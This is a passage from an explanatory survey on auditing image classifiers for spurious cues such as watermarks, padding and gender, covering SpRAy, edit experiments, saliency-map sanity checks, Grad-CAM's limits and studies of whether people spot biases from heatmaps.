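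Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy in 2019 on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches and feeds that summary to a linear classifier. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

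For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse maps separated into four groups. In one group the maps marked a horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. In the remaining two groups, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, the maps marked a source tag, a small line of text crediting the website the photograph came from. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, usually at the bottom left. The photographs did not separate this way when the researchers clustered them directly, and neither did the network's maps.

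Researchers had already noticed the tag by looking at individual maps, although people sometimes credit SpRAy with the discovery. The horse images therefore tested whether SpRAy could recover a known cue. SpRAy found a new cue in the aeroplane images. The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its edges. Around an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced strips of plain blue. SpRAy isolated a small group of aeroplane maps that marked the strips at the top and bottom, which nobody had spotted when inspecting maps for all 20 classes by hand.

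### Why the edit shows reliance

The researchers edited photographs to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag as a cue for horses. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

These edits are much better evidence of reliance than the heatmaps. A heatmap divides up the score of one unchanged photograph, partly according to the rules of the saliency method. For the Fisher vector classifier, the researchers spread each patch's relevance evenly over all its pixels, so some heat near the tag could have come from something beside it. In 2026, researchers also challenged the use of watermark heatmaps as evidence, as the next section discusses. An edit changes only the tag, so any change in the prediction must come from the edit.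 Removing the tag showed that the classifier could not recognise that horse without it, and adding the tag showed that it was enough to make the classifier label that car a horse. The neural network served as a control. Its output hardly changed when the tag was removed, so it is unlikely that the edit had just spoiled the picture.

Comparing unedited photographs with and without a cue gives weaker evidence that a classifier uses the cue. For example, both classifiers recognised horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, which suggests that both used the hurdles. But people often photograph jumping horses from the front, which makes the horses look tall and narrow. The network's maps also marked the horse and the rider's knees rather than the hurdle, so the horse's pose could explain the network's better results. Painting out the hurdle would have tested directly whether the network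 relied on it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the tag edits with a few pictures and don't report how often the prediction changed. *S²COPE* (2026) reports such a rate for a skin lesion classifier. In a collection of 29,967 skin images, coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside benign lesions. A model that generates short visual descriptions produced "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without being told about the patches. The researchers then inserted a patch into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier got 74.9% of them wrong. After they removed training images with patches and retrained the final classifier, the error rate was still 59.9%.

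### A two-by-two edit of face and clothing

Testing an occupation classifier takes a slightly larger experiment, because the auditor wants to compare a suspect cue with a legitimate one. Suppose the auditor makes four versions of one photograph, combining a man's or a woman's face with a white coat or surgical scrubs, and keeps the pose, background and lighting the same. The table gives invented probabilities for the class "doctor".

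| | White coat | Scrubs | Effect of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's face | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Woman's face | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Effect of face | 0.30 | 0.25 | |

The average effects are

$$\text{face} = \frac{(0.90 - 0.60) + (0.40 - 0.15)}{2} = 0.275$$

$$\text{clothing} = \frac{(0.90 - 0.40) + (0.60 - 0.15)}{2} = 0.475$$

The classifier relies more on clothing than on the face, but the face has more than half as much effect as the clothing. A saliency map of the man in the coat might show nearly all the saliency on the coat, and an auditor who checked only that map would probably approve the model.

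If the classifier in this example predicts "doctor" whenever the probability is above 0.5, it labels both people doctors in the coat and nurses in scrubs, so swapping the face never changes the label. An auditor who counted only changed labels would find no effect of gender. In a less clear photograph, where the probabilities with the coat were 0.70 for the man and 0.40 for the woman, the same difference of 0.30 would make the classifier label the woman a nurse. The auditor should therefore record the probabilities or class scores as well as the labels, and repeat the experiment on many photographs.

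The effect of the face is nearly the same with either kind of clothing. If it were zero with the coat and large with scrubs, the classifier would be using gender only when the clothing left the occupation unclear. Testing hair separately from the face would require eight versions of each photograph. The same design works for multimodal models, which take both images and text, and researchers have tested some of them with edited portraits.

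### Artefacts of editing

An edited photograph can differ from the original in ways the auditor did not intend. Swapping a face may leave a visible seam or change the skin colour, apparent age or expression. Comparing the classifier's outputs on the two photographs then measures the combined effect of all these changes.

As a control, the auditor can replace the man's face with another man's. Suppose the original photograph has a doctor probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.90 with a different man's face and to 0.60 with a woman's. The fall of 0.05 reflects the editing and the change of person. The difference of 0.30 between the two edited versions is a better estimate of the effect of apparent gender than the full drop of 0.35, because both versions were edited the same way. For the same reason, all four cells of the table should contain edited images. The auditor should also repeat the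 swap with several faces, since one woman may look younger than the man she replaces.

The aeroplane experiment shows how hard it is to find a neutral edit. As alternatives to repeating the edge pixels, Lapuschkin and colleagues mirrored the picture, cropped it to a square, or filled the strips with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five lowered the average aeroplane score on photographs of aeroplanes, noise the most and sky blue the least. But noise adds strong texture that the network may treat as evidence against an aeroplane, and cropping removes part of the scene and enlarges the rest, so neither measures only the effect of losing the plain border. In some photographs, sky-blue strips raised the score and made the map highlight the border more strongly.

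In a second test, on photographs of other objects, plain strips in a suitable colour gave higher aeroplane scores than textured ones. The difference was larger for strips at the top and bottom than for strips at the sides. The evidence for the padding cue is good because several imperfect edits gave similar results. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the researchers think the network relied mainly on the aeroplanes.

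Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that simple edits such as blurring often work poorly with modern large image models. Image generators make more natural pictures but have their own biases. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) prompted a generator for a person wearing a tie, and it almost always produced a man. An auditor who compared generated people with and without ties could therefore mistake an effect of gender for an effect of ties. The auditor can avoid this problem by restricting the edit to a masked region and checking that the pixels outside it are unchanged.

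### Averaging heat over named segments

SpRAy groups maps by where the heat falls, so it can split one cue into several groups. The source tag ended up in two groups because its position differed between upright and wide photographs. Hinns and Martens argue that a watermark in varying positions would produce many such groups. SpRAy can also miss a cue that affects only a few images. Hinns and Martens instead use software that outlines and names parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "mane". They rank the parts of each image by average heat, then combine the ranks of parts with the same name across all images.

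They tested this on networks trained to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs. Once 15% of the zebra images had a watermark, it ranked clearly among the most important of the 12 segments. Accuracy hardly depended on the watermark until the share passed 25%. At 25%, accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 points, although the watermark's average rank was already about 2.3. With the strongest bias, the rank was 1.5 and the difference was 50 points, because the network classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

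Hinns and Martens conclude that the maps reveal the shortcut before accuracy does. This is plausible because accuracy changes only when predicted labels change, but the maps might also have overstated a cue that barely affected the network. Comparing the zebra score of each photograph with and without its watermark would help to decide between these explanations, and the researchers already had both versions of every test image. They had also put "watermark" on the list of segments, but for a cue that nobody suspects, the segmentation software would have to propose the segment itself.

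The method did better at suggesting cues in a collection of photographs of six actions, such as climbing and fishing, where each action usually appears in the same kind of setting. Hinns and Martens trained one network on these photographs and another on a more varied mixture, then plotted the most influential segments for three actions in each network. The person ranked first in only one of the six plots. Rocks and water often ranked higher, even for the network trained on the more varied mixture.

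### Tracing an error to the training images

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, a network misclassified a sheep as a cow because the image lacked a red patch, but Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. The paper's method computes a map over the training images, where the patch is visible.

It first finds the training images that had the most influence on the test photograph. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for its error on one image, the influence score is the cosine similarity of two gradients:

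$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{test image}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{training image})\big)$$

A score near 1 means that the same small change to the weights would reduce the error on both images. A negative score means that learning from the training image would increase the error on the test image. The method then calculates how much $S$ would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, and displays the result as a heatmap. For a misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the patch, and the heatmap marked the patch.

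The researchers also tested the maps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They kept the 20% of pixels that a map ranked highest in a training image, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the altered image. Across 1,000 pairs of training and test images, this reduced the error on the test image by 0.08 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% of the pixels increased it by 0.08. The maps therefore identify pixels that affect what the network learns about the test image.

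For an occupation classifier, an auditor could start with an image of a female doctor that the network labels a nurse, then check whether the highlighted regions in the influential training images fall on the hair or the uniform. This requires access to the training data.

### Searching through captions and outputs

Other methods look for cues in text descriptions of the images. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study models that rank photographs by how well they match a phrase. They use a separate model to caption every photograph, then extract the objects and attributes mentioned in the captions and compare how often each occurs among the top-ranked photographs and in the whole collection. An object or attribute that is much more common among the top-ranked photographs is associated with the phrase.

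The captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that these need not reverse the result. If the captioner mentions an attribute in a share $\alpha$ of the photographs that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, then on average

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the attribute's frequency at the top minus its frequency overall. Suppose 50% of the people ranked highest for "doctor" wear glasses, compared with 30% overall. A captioner that notices 80% of glasses and invents them for 10% of other people would report a difference of 0.7 × 0.20, or 14 points instead of 20. The proof assumes that the error rates are the same in both sets. If the captioner tends to imagine glasses on anyone in a white coat, it could report an association that doesn't exist.

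SPELUNKA used the discovered attributes to predict which photographs would rank highly, and reached an average AUROC of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Parent and colleagues also searched for "person" in two collections of faces. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both. With one model, Asian women were over-represented by 19 points in the first collection and 17 in the second. Some of the other agreements mean little, such as an association with shirts that fell from 6 points to 0.4.

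*UNBOX* (2026) needs only a classifier's output probabilities. It generates images that the classifier confidently assigns to the target class, and a vision–language model lists their details. The researchers used these descriptions to sort the training images into groups and correct the model. The corrected model reached 88.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. An outside auditor could run the search, but validating the descriptions this way requires the training data.

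### Agents that form and test hypotheses

Li and colleagues automated the search for cues and their confirmation. They gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tools for querying a classifier and for generating and editing images. This agent proposes a cue, runs experiments and writes a conclusion. A separate copy of the language model then describes ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. If the classifier's scores on images generated from these descriptions don't separate as expected, the agent starts another round. Most searches ended after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

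The test set had 130 artificial models with known cues, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly if a woman wore the apron. When the cue was strong, another language model rated the agent's description above those from simpler methods about 60% of the time, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no difference. The agent also did worse on cues that run against stereotypes, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly to women, probably because its language model treated them as unlikely. This is a serious weakness in a search for unexpected cues, though the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

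Ten further models each had two cues. The agent found both cues in four of the five models that required them together, but in only one of the five that accepted either. In three of the latter five it found neither cue, which doesn't support Li and colleagues' suggestion that it stopped looking once it had found one. When a detector responded to benches that were either wooden or on a beach, the agent concluded that it responded to traditional park benches in natural settings. An occupation classifier that can recognise gender from either the face or the hair would pose the same problem, because editing only one might change its output very little.

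The agent also examined CLIP, the image–text matching model, and concluded that it recognises teachers by classrooms and scientists by laboratories. On generated images, the teacher score averaged 0.22 with a classroom and 0.17 without one. On real photographs, the scores were 0.25 and 0.23, so the difference was less than half as large. For scientists, the difference fell from 0.06 to 0.04. The real photographs with and without each setting were not edited versions of the same image, so other differences between them could also have affected the scores.

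The researchers tested how well the agent copes with faulty tools by making the image generator ignore half of its instructions. The agent detected the problem in 80% of these trials. It also identified a tie detector's bias towards men however strongly the researchers skewed the generator towards men or women, but it needed more rounds when the generator was skewed towards men.

### Concepts inside the network

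Researchers can also search the network's internal activations for spurious cues. Vitry and colleagues look for directions that correspond to a spurious cue, without using any labels for it. Suppressing these directions substantially raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, go further and map how concepts feed into one another. They train a second network to reproduce part of the computation in each layer of a vision transformer, using only a few active features at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as wheels or windows. The weights between features form a graph called a concept circuit. To find spurious cues, the researchers look for features that are strongly connected to a class but rarely active in photographs of it. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for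 hummingbirds, without using annotations of either. Both match earlier findings, and the researchers report no other classes.

Chen and colleagues call a feature "causal" if it has a strong connection and is often active. This criterion would probably fail for doctors and nurses. Most photographs of nurses show women, so a feature for long hair would often be active along with the class and would count as legitimate evidence. To avoid this, an auditor would need photographs with equal numbers of male and female nurses. Chen and colleagues also warn that strong weights can join features that have little to do with each other, especially if the features are rarely active together. The search selects exactly those pairs. They acknowledge that the graphs don't fully capture causal relations.

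They therefore tested the circuits on Waterbirds by replacing the features that seemed to represent the background with their average values. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen active features lowered accuracy on those waterbirds to 22%, so the choice of features mattered. However, the researchers give no figures for birds on water.

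## Why a map can mark a region the model does not rely on

Auditors don't always edit the image to check a saliency map, especially when the map marks something as plainly irrelevant as a watermark. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a map alone is enough to show that a model relies on the marked region. The researchers trained some networks that used a watermark as a cue and others that did not, then compared the maps.

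### The watermark experiment

The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, a pale, translucent logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a spurious cue for "dog". In the second, it appeared on half of each class, and the third had no logo. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

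The next table gives each kind of network's AUROC, the chance that a random dog photograph gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph.

| Watermark in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with 50% of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

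The AUROC of the networks in the first row fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped predicting the class, so these networks had used it. The balanced networks in the second row scored the same on all three test sets, so they had not learned the watermark as a cue.

Clark and colleagues then explained every network with five methods. These were Integrated Gradients, its close relative Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, an older method that resembles Guided Backpropagation. They took the absolute value of each map and calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

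$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{average importance of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average importance of all pixels}}$$

A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels receive twice the average. These are the figures for watermarked photographs of dogs:

| Method | Watermark was a cue | Watermark was balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
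| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter (uses no network) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

In the same photographs without the watermark, those pixels scored between 0.97 and 1.24. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation (R²) in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a cue or balanced in training explained only 2% or 3%. An auditor who saw the watermark highlighted in the map of a network trained with balanced watermarks would probably report a shortcut that the network had never learned.

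The 3% figure somewhat overstates the failure because the researchers calculated it over test images with and without the watermark together, and the large difference between those two sets leaves little variation for anything else to explain. For watermarked dogs alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that training explains about 12% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 21% for LRP-αβ. A random Integrated Gradients map from the networks that used the watermark would score higher than one from the balanced networks about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The maps therefore carry some information about what the networks learned, but far too little to judge a single network without a baseline.

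The watermark's importance was highest in the networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark, so an unfamiliar logo over part of the picture does seem to disturb them a little. But the watermark can't be a shortcut they learned in training, which is what an auditor is looking for.

### Prominent edges and bright pixels

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow visual prominence, meaning sharp edges and high pixel values in the test photograph. The edge filter in the last row of the table supports this, because its score of 1.58 is close to what four of the five methods gave for the balanced networks. For each pixel, the filter adds the four neighbouring values and subtracts four times the pixel's own value, which gives zero in an even area and a large number at an edge.

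In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) explained why a gradient map might resemble the output of an edge filter. They analysed a network that applies one 3×3 convolutional filter, sets negative outputs to zero and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In an even area, the same positions are active for every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the set of active positions changes, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the filter has learned. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

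Clark and colleagues repeated their experiment with reversed colour values, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the lightest, to separate the effect of edges from that of brightness. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed almost the same as before. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its pixels. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. These three methods in effect multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, so they give a pale watermark more importance when pale pixels have large values than when they have small ones.

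In a second experiment, with animals and vehicles, the researchers changed the brightness of whole photographs. The importance that four of the methods gave to brightness again depended on how bright the test image was, regardless of the role brightness had played in training. Deconvolution was the exception. It gave brightness extra importance in darkened and brightened pictures only when brightness had predicted the class, as a useful method should. This is a weak reason to prefer it, though, because its maps in the watermark experiment were no better than those of the other methods.

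### Suppressor features

A suppressor feature has no statistical association with the label, but it helps a model by cancelling noise in a feature that is associated with it. The numbers below are invented, but the example follows the standard two-feature one in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). Suppose a doctor's coat has a brightness of 3, a nurse's tunic has a brightness of 1, and strong lighting adds 4 to everything in the photograph, including the dark wall behind the person.

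| Photograph | Clothing | Wall | Clothing minus wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, dim light | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Nurse, dim light | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Doctor, strong light | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Nurse, strong light | 5 | 4 | 1 |

No cut-off on the clothing alone classifies all four photographs correctly, because the nurse in strong light is brighter than the doctor in dim light. The wall alone is useless. But if $s$ is the true brightness of the clothing and $d$ is the effect of the light, subtracting the wall gives a perfect answer:

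$$(s + d) - d = s$$

If a model gives the clothing a weight of 1 and the wall a weight of −1, its gradient map, shown in absolute values, marks both equally.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports a benchmark in which many popular explanation methods performed poorly when suppressors were present. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that such methods cannot identify confounders, because they cannot distinguish suppressors from features associated with the label.

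The model does use the wall. Darkening the wall from 4 to 0 in the photograph of the nurse in strong light would raise the score from 1 to 5, and the model would predict "doctor". The map is a false alarm only if the auditor takes it to mean that the model associates certain walls with certain jobs.

A face could act as a suppressor too, since the brightness of the skin carries information about the lighting. Replacing a man's face with an equally bright woman's face would then leave the score unchanged, while darkening the same man's face would change it. An auditor with labelled photographs can also check whether the marked feature differs between the classes. Whether the feature is a suppressor matters because, as Clark and colleagues point out, "correcting" a model for using one could make it less accurate for no benefit.

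Suppression does not seem to explain the watermark results. A balanced watermark could be a suppressor, because a network might subtract it from the parts of the animal it covers. If that were the main cause, the networks trained with a balanced watermark should have given it more importance than the networks trained without one, but they gave it less.

### The randomisation tests of 2018

Eight years earlier, Adebayo and colleagues had warned about maps that hardly depend on the network and proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and measured how much the map changed. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't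 be showing what the network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the map's values became unrelated to the original almost at once. Grad-CAM's pass was less clear than later summaries suggest. The researchers judged that its maps changed, but on their ImageNet network it scored close to the two failed methods on a measure that compares the local structure of two images.

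Later researchers accepted the principle behind the tests but disputed what a failure proves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute failures to the choice of images. Most ImageNet photographs have one central object, so a correct map of the trained network and a map of a random network could both mark it. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation now passed, since its maps marked only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. The evidence is a few example maps without counts, but it is enough to show that whether a method passes can depend on the task.

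*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. First, a map of random dots would get an excellent score because it would change completely every time, which helps to explain why noisy gradient maps did so well. When Binder and colleagues instead measured how well the maps predicted the effect of hiding parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient methods. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake, no upper layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation.

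The tests are therefore useful for catching a map that ignores the network, but they are a poor way to rank methods. Passing them also doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a map can change when the weights change and still give a prominent watermark too much importance.

### How far the watermark result reaches

Taking absolute values may have made the maps less useful in the watermark experiment. Clark and colleagues did this to measure general importance rather than evidence for one class. But if a network has learned to associate the logo with dogs, the logo should consistently raise the dog score across photographs. In a balanced network, the logo's effects might be positive in some pixels and negative in others, and largely cancel. Absolute values remove this difference. In the 2018 tests, randomisation changed the signs in Integrated Gradients maps but not the absolute values,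 which suggests that signed maps would have separated the networks better. An auditor who uses one of these five methods should keep the signs and fix the target class.

The researchers also tested only one small network design, on images of 128 by 128 pixels, with the methods' default settings. They compared the watermark's importance with that of the average pixel, not the animal, so the maps may have given the cats and dogs even more importance than the watermark. The result does not affect Lapuschkin and colleagues' edits of the horse photographs, which showed reliance on the source tag without any heatmap.

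For occupation audits, the biggest gap is that the five methods did not include Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM does not multiply by pixel values, and it discards negative evidence for a chosen class, whereas the experiment turned that evidence positive. There is also some evidence that Grad-CAM follows what a model uses. In Yang and Kim's experiment, the dog was at least as prominent as a translucent logo, yet the Grad-CAM heat on the dog closely tracked each model's reliance on it. A toy example in Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook that an AI model largely wrote, fits this result. Grad-CAM peaked on a white marker in the corner of every image for a network trained to depend on the marker, and in no image for a network trained without it.

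Grad-CAM can mark regions that do not matter for a different reason. It gives each filter one weight for the whole image. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) explains that each filter's contribution therefore has to copy the pattern of its feature map or exactly invert it. Suppose a filter has an activation of 4 in both a top cell and a bottom cell, but the class score depends only on the top one. The gradients are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 0.4. HiResCAM does not average the gradients, so it gives the top cell 0.8 and the bottom cell 0.

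In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG-16 so that the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row image could not affect the output. Any heat a saliency map put in those rows was therefore certain to be an error. They trained the network on ImageNet to a respectable accuracy, then made 200 test images with one animal in the bottom rows and another of the same kind above them. To measure the heat in the bottom rows, they took the square root of the sum of the map's squared values there and divided it by the same quantity for the whole image. HiResCAM scored exactly 0. Grad-CAM averaged about 0.22, which is well below the 0.49 a completely flat map would score but still enough to mislead someone looking at a single picture.

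HiResCAM does not fully solve the problem, because its maps were blank over 61% of the image when only 24% was invisible to the model. The fault in Grad-CAM does not arise in networks such as ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, for a simple network with random weights, the expected Grad-CAM score of each cell has a lower bound that rises with the pixel values in the patch of image beneath it, even in parts of the image that cannot affect the network's output. An untrained network's map therefore tends to give higher scores to bright areas. Training may remove most of this tendency, but the result is a reason not to assume that Grad-CAM is immune to the effect of prominence.

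### What prominence implies for faces

None of these experiments measured how strongly maps mark the face when an occupation classifier ignores it, so what follows is an inference. A face has strong edges around the eyes, mouth and hairline, and photographers usually light it well and keep it in focus. A method that favours prominent structures should therefore mark faces fairly often, even in an unbiased model. This could be one reason why 16% of the maps from Tong and Kagal's balanced model marked the face or hair. An example from Binder and colleagues gives a more direct hint. After they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, an LRP map still marked a person's facial features and hat, but not the plain skin.

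Saliency maps could also show false differences between groups when some faces have more prominent features, such as the edges added by make-up or heavy-framed glasses. If the method multiplies by pixel values, an audit could report that a network relies more on the faces of light-skinned nurses when only pixel brightness differs. Grad-CAM is probably less affected, but an auditor comparing groups should check this before reporting a difference.

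### Baseline checks

The easiest check is to compare the saliency map with the output of an edge filter. The auditor runs the filter on the same photographs, takes absolute values, and uses the same region masks to measure how much of the output falls in each region. If 30% of the saliency falls on the face and the filter puts 28% of its output there, the 30% is hardly evidence that the model relies on the face. If the filter puts only 12% there, edges alone don't explain the map. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so the auditor should first average the filter's output over the same grid. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark of sixteen explanation methods, included two edge filters as baselines for this purpose. A match with the filter does not show that the model ignores the face, though, because a network can rely on a face that also has strong edges.

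A second check replaces the network's weights with random ones. The auditor should do this several times, since each random network gives a different map, and compare both the share of heat on the face and the general look of the maps. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports this test on a plant disease classifier. Randomising the last stage and the final classifier made the Grad-CAM maps almost uniform, and they no longer followed the leaf. This shows that the original maps depended on the trained weights, but the network still may not have relied on the spots they marked.

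*Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026), a study of a network that searches telescope data for artificial radio signals, combines a randomised network with two other steps. In one, the author subtracted the map of an image without a signal from the map of the same image with one, to cancel out the background. Subtraction would not have prevented the false alarm in the watermark experiment, where it left the logo as almost the only visible structure for all three kinds of network. The other step, erasing the three regions that Grad-CAM ranked highest, is more convincing. The author decided in advance that, in at least 9 of 12 samples, erasing them had to remove at least half of what the signal had added to the score.

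The most informative baseline is another network that has not learned the cue, but the auditor has to choose it carefully. With Integrated Gradients, the networks that used the watermark scored 1.80, while those trained without any watermarks scored 2.31. An auditor comparing these two groups would have concluded that the first gave the watermark unusually little weight. The balanced networks, which were trained with the watermark equally often on cats and dogs, scored 1.64, so a comparison with them would have given the right answer. The baseline for a suspected gender cue should likewise be a balanced model, not one trained on photographs with the faces cropped out or blurred.

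## Whether people find the bias when shown the maps

A saliency map audit also depends on the person reading the maps. Since 2016, researchers have tested readers by showing them maps from classifiers with known faults and asking what they conclude. The first results were encouraging, but most later experiments with harder cues were not.

### Wolves in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

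The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

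| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named the snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 students naming the snow is too large to be chance, but the maps may not explain all of it. Every student looked at the photographs twice, and no comparison group looked twice without maps. The two errors were also a strong hint, since 12 students named the snow from the predictions alone. The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier, so a student who distrusted every classifier would have seemed good at detecting bias.

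The Grad-CAM paper includes a test of trust with 54 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Selvaraju and colleagues showed them maps from VGG-16 and the older, less accurate AlexNet (79% and 69% average precision on everyday photographs), using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with +2 meaning that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation maps and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM maps.

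The workers therefore recognised the better network from its maps alone. But neither network had a planted bias, and people may have preferred the map that outlined the object more neatly. Both methods later failed the randomisation tests of 2018, so a neat outline is weak evidence that a network is good.

### Predicting what a biased model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky–wolf experiment with much better controls. They asked people to predict the model's answers on new photographs instead of asking them about trust, reasoning that anyone who has understood the model's rule can apply it.

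Each of the 242 participants saw at most one kind of map, with about 30 people per group. One group saw no maps, and another saw heatmaps that marked visually striking areas, independent of the model. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's predictions and their group's maps, if any, then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs without maps. The model misclassified about half of the animals, so someone who went by the animal alone would predict its answers correctly only about 50% of the time.

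| Maps shown during study | Correct predictions in the third round |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Unrelated to the model | 61.4% |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 67.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% |

Only Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps. If each participant either knew the snow rule and applied it perfectly, or went by the animal and was right half the time, then 68% of the Grad-CAM group would have found the rule, compared with 26% of the group without maps.

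This is the best evidence that maps can help people find a cue nobody has told them about, but the conditions were favourable. Snow covers a large part of a photograph and looks nothing like a wolf, and half of the predictions were wrong. An auditor who checks a random sample of predictions from a model with 90% accuracy will see, on average, one error in ten.

None of the methods helped on a harder task, in which Colin and colleagues asked 241 other people to predict when a standard ImageNet network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. The network again misclassified half of the photographs. In the last round, the Grad-CAM group scored 54.1% and the group without maps scored 58.8%.

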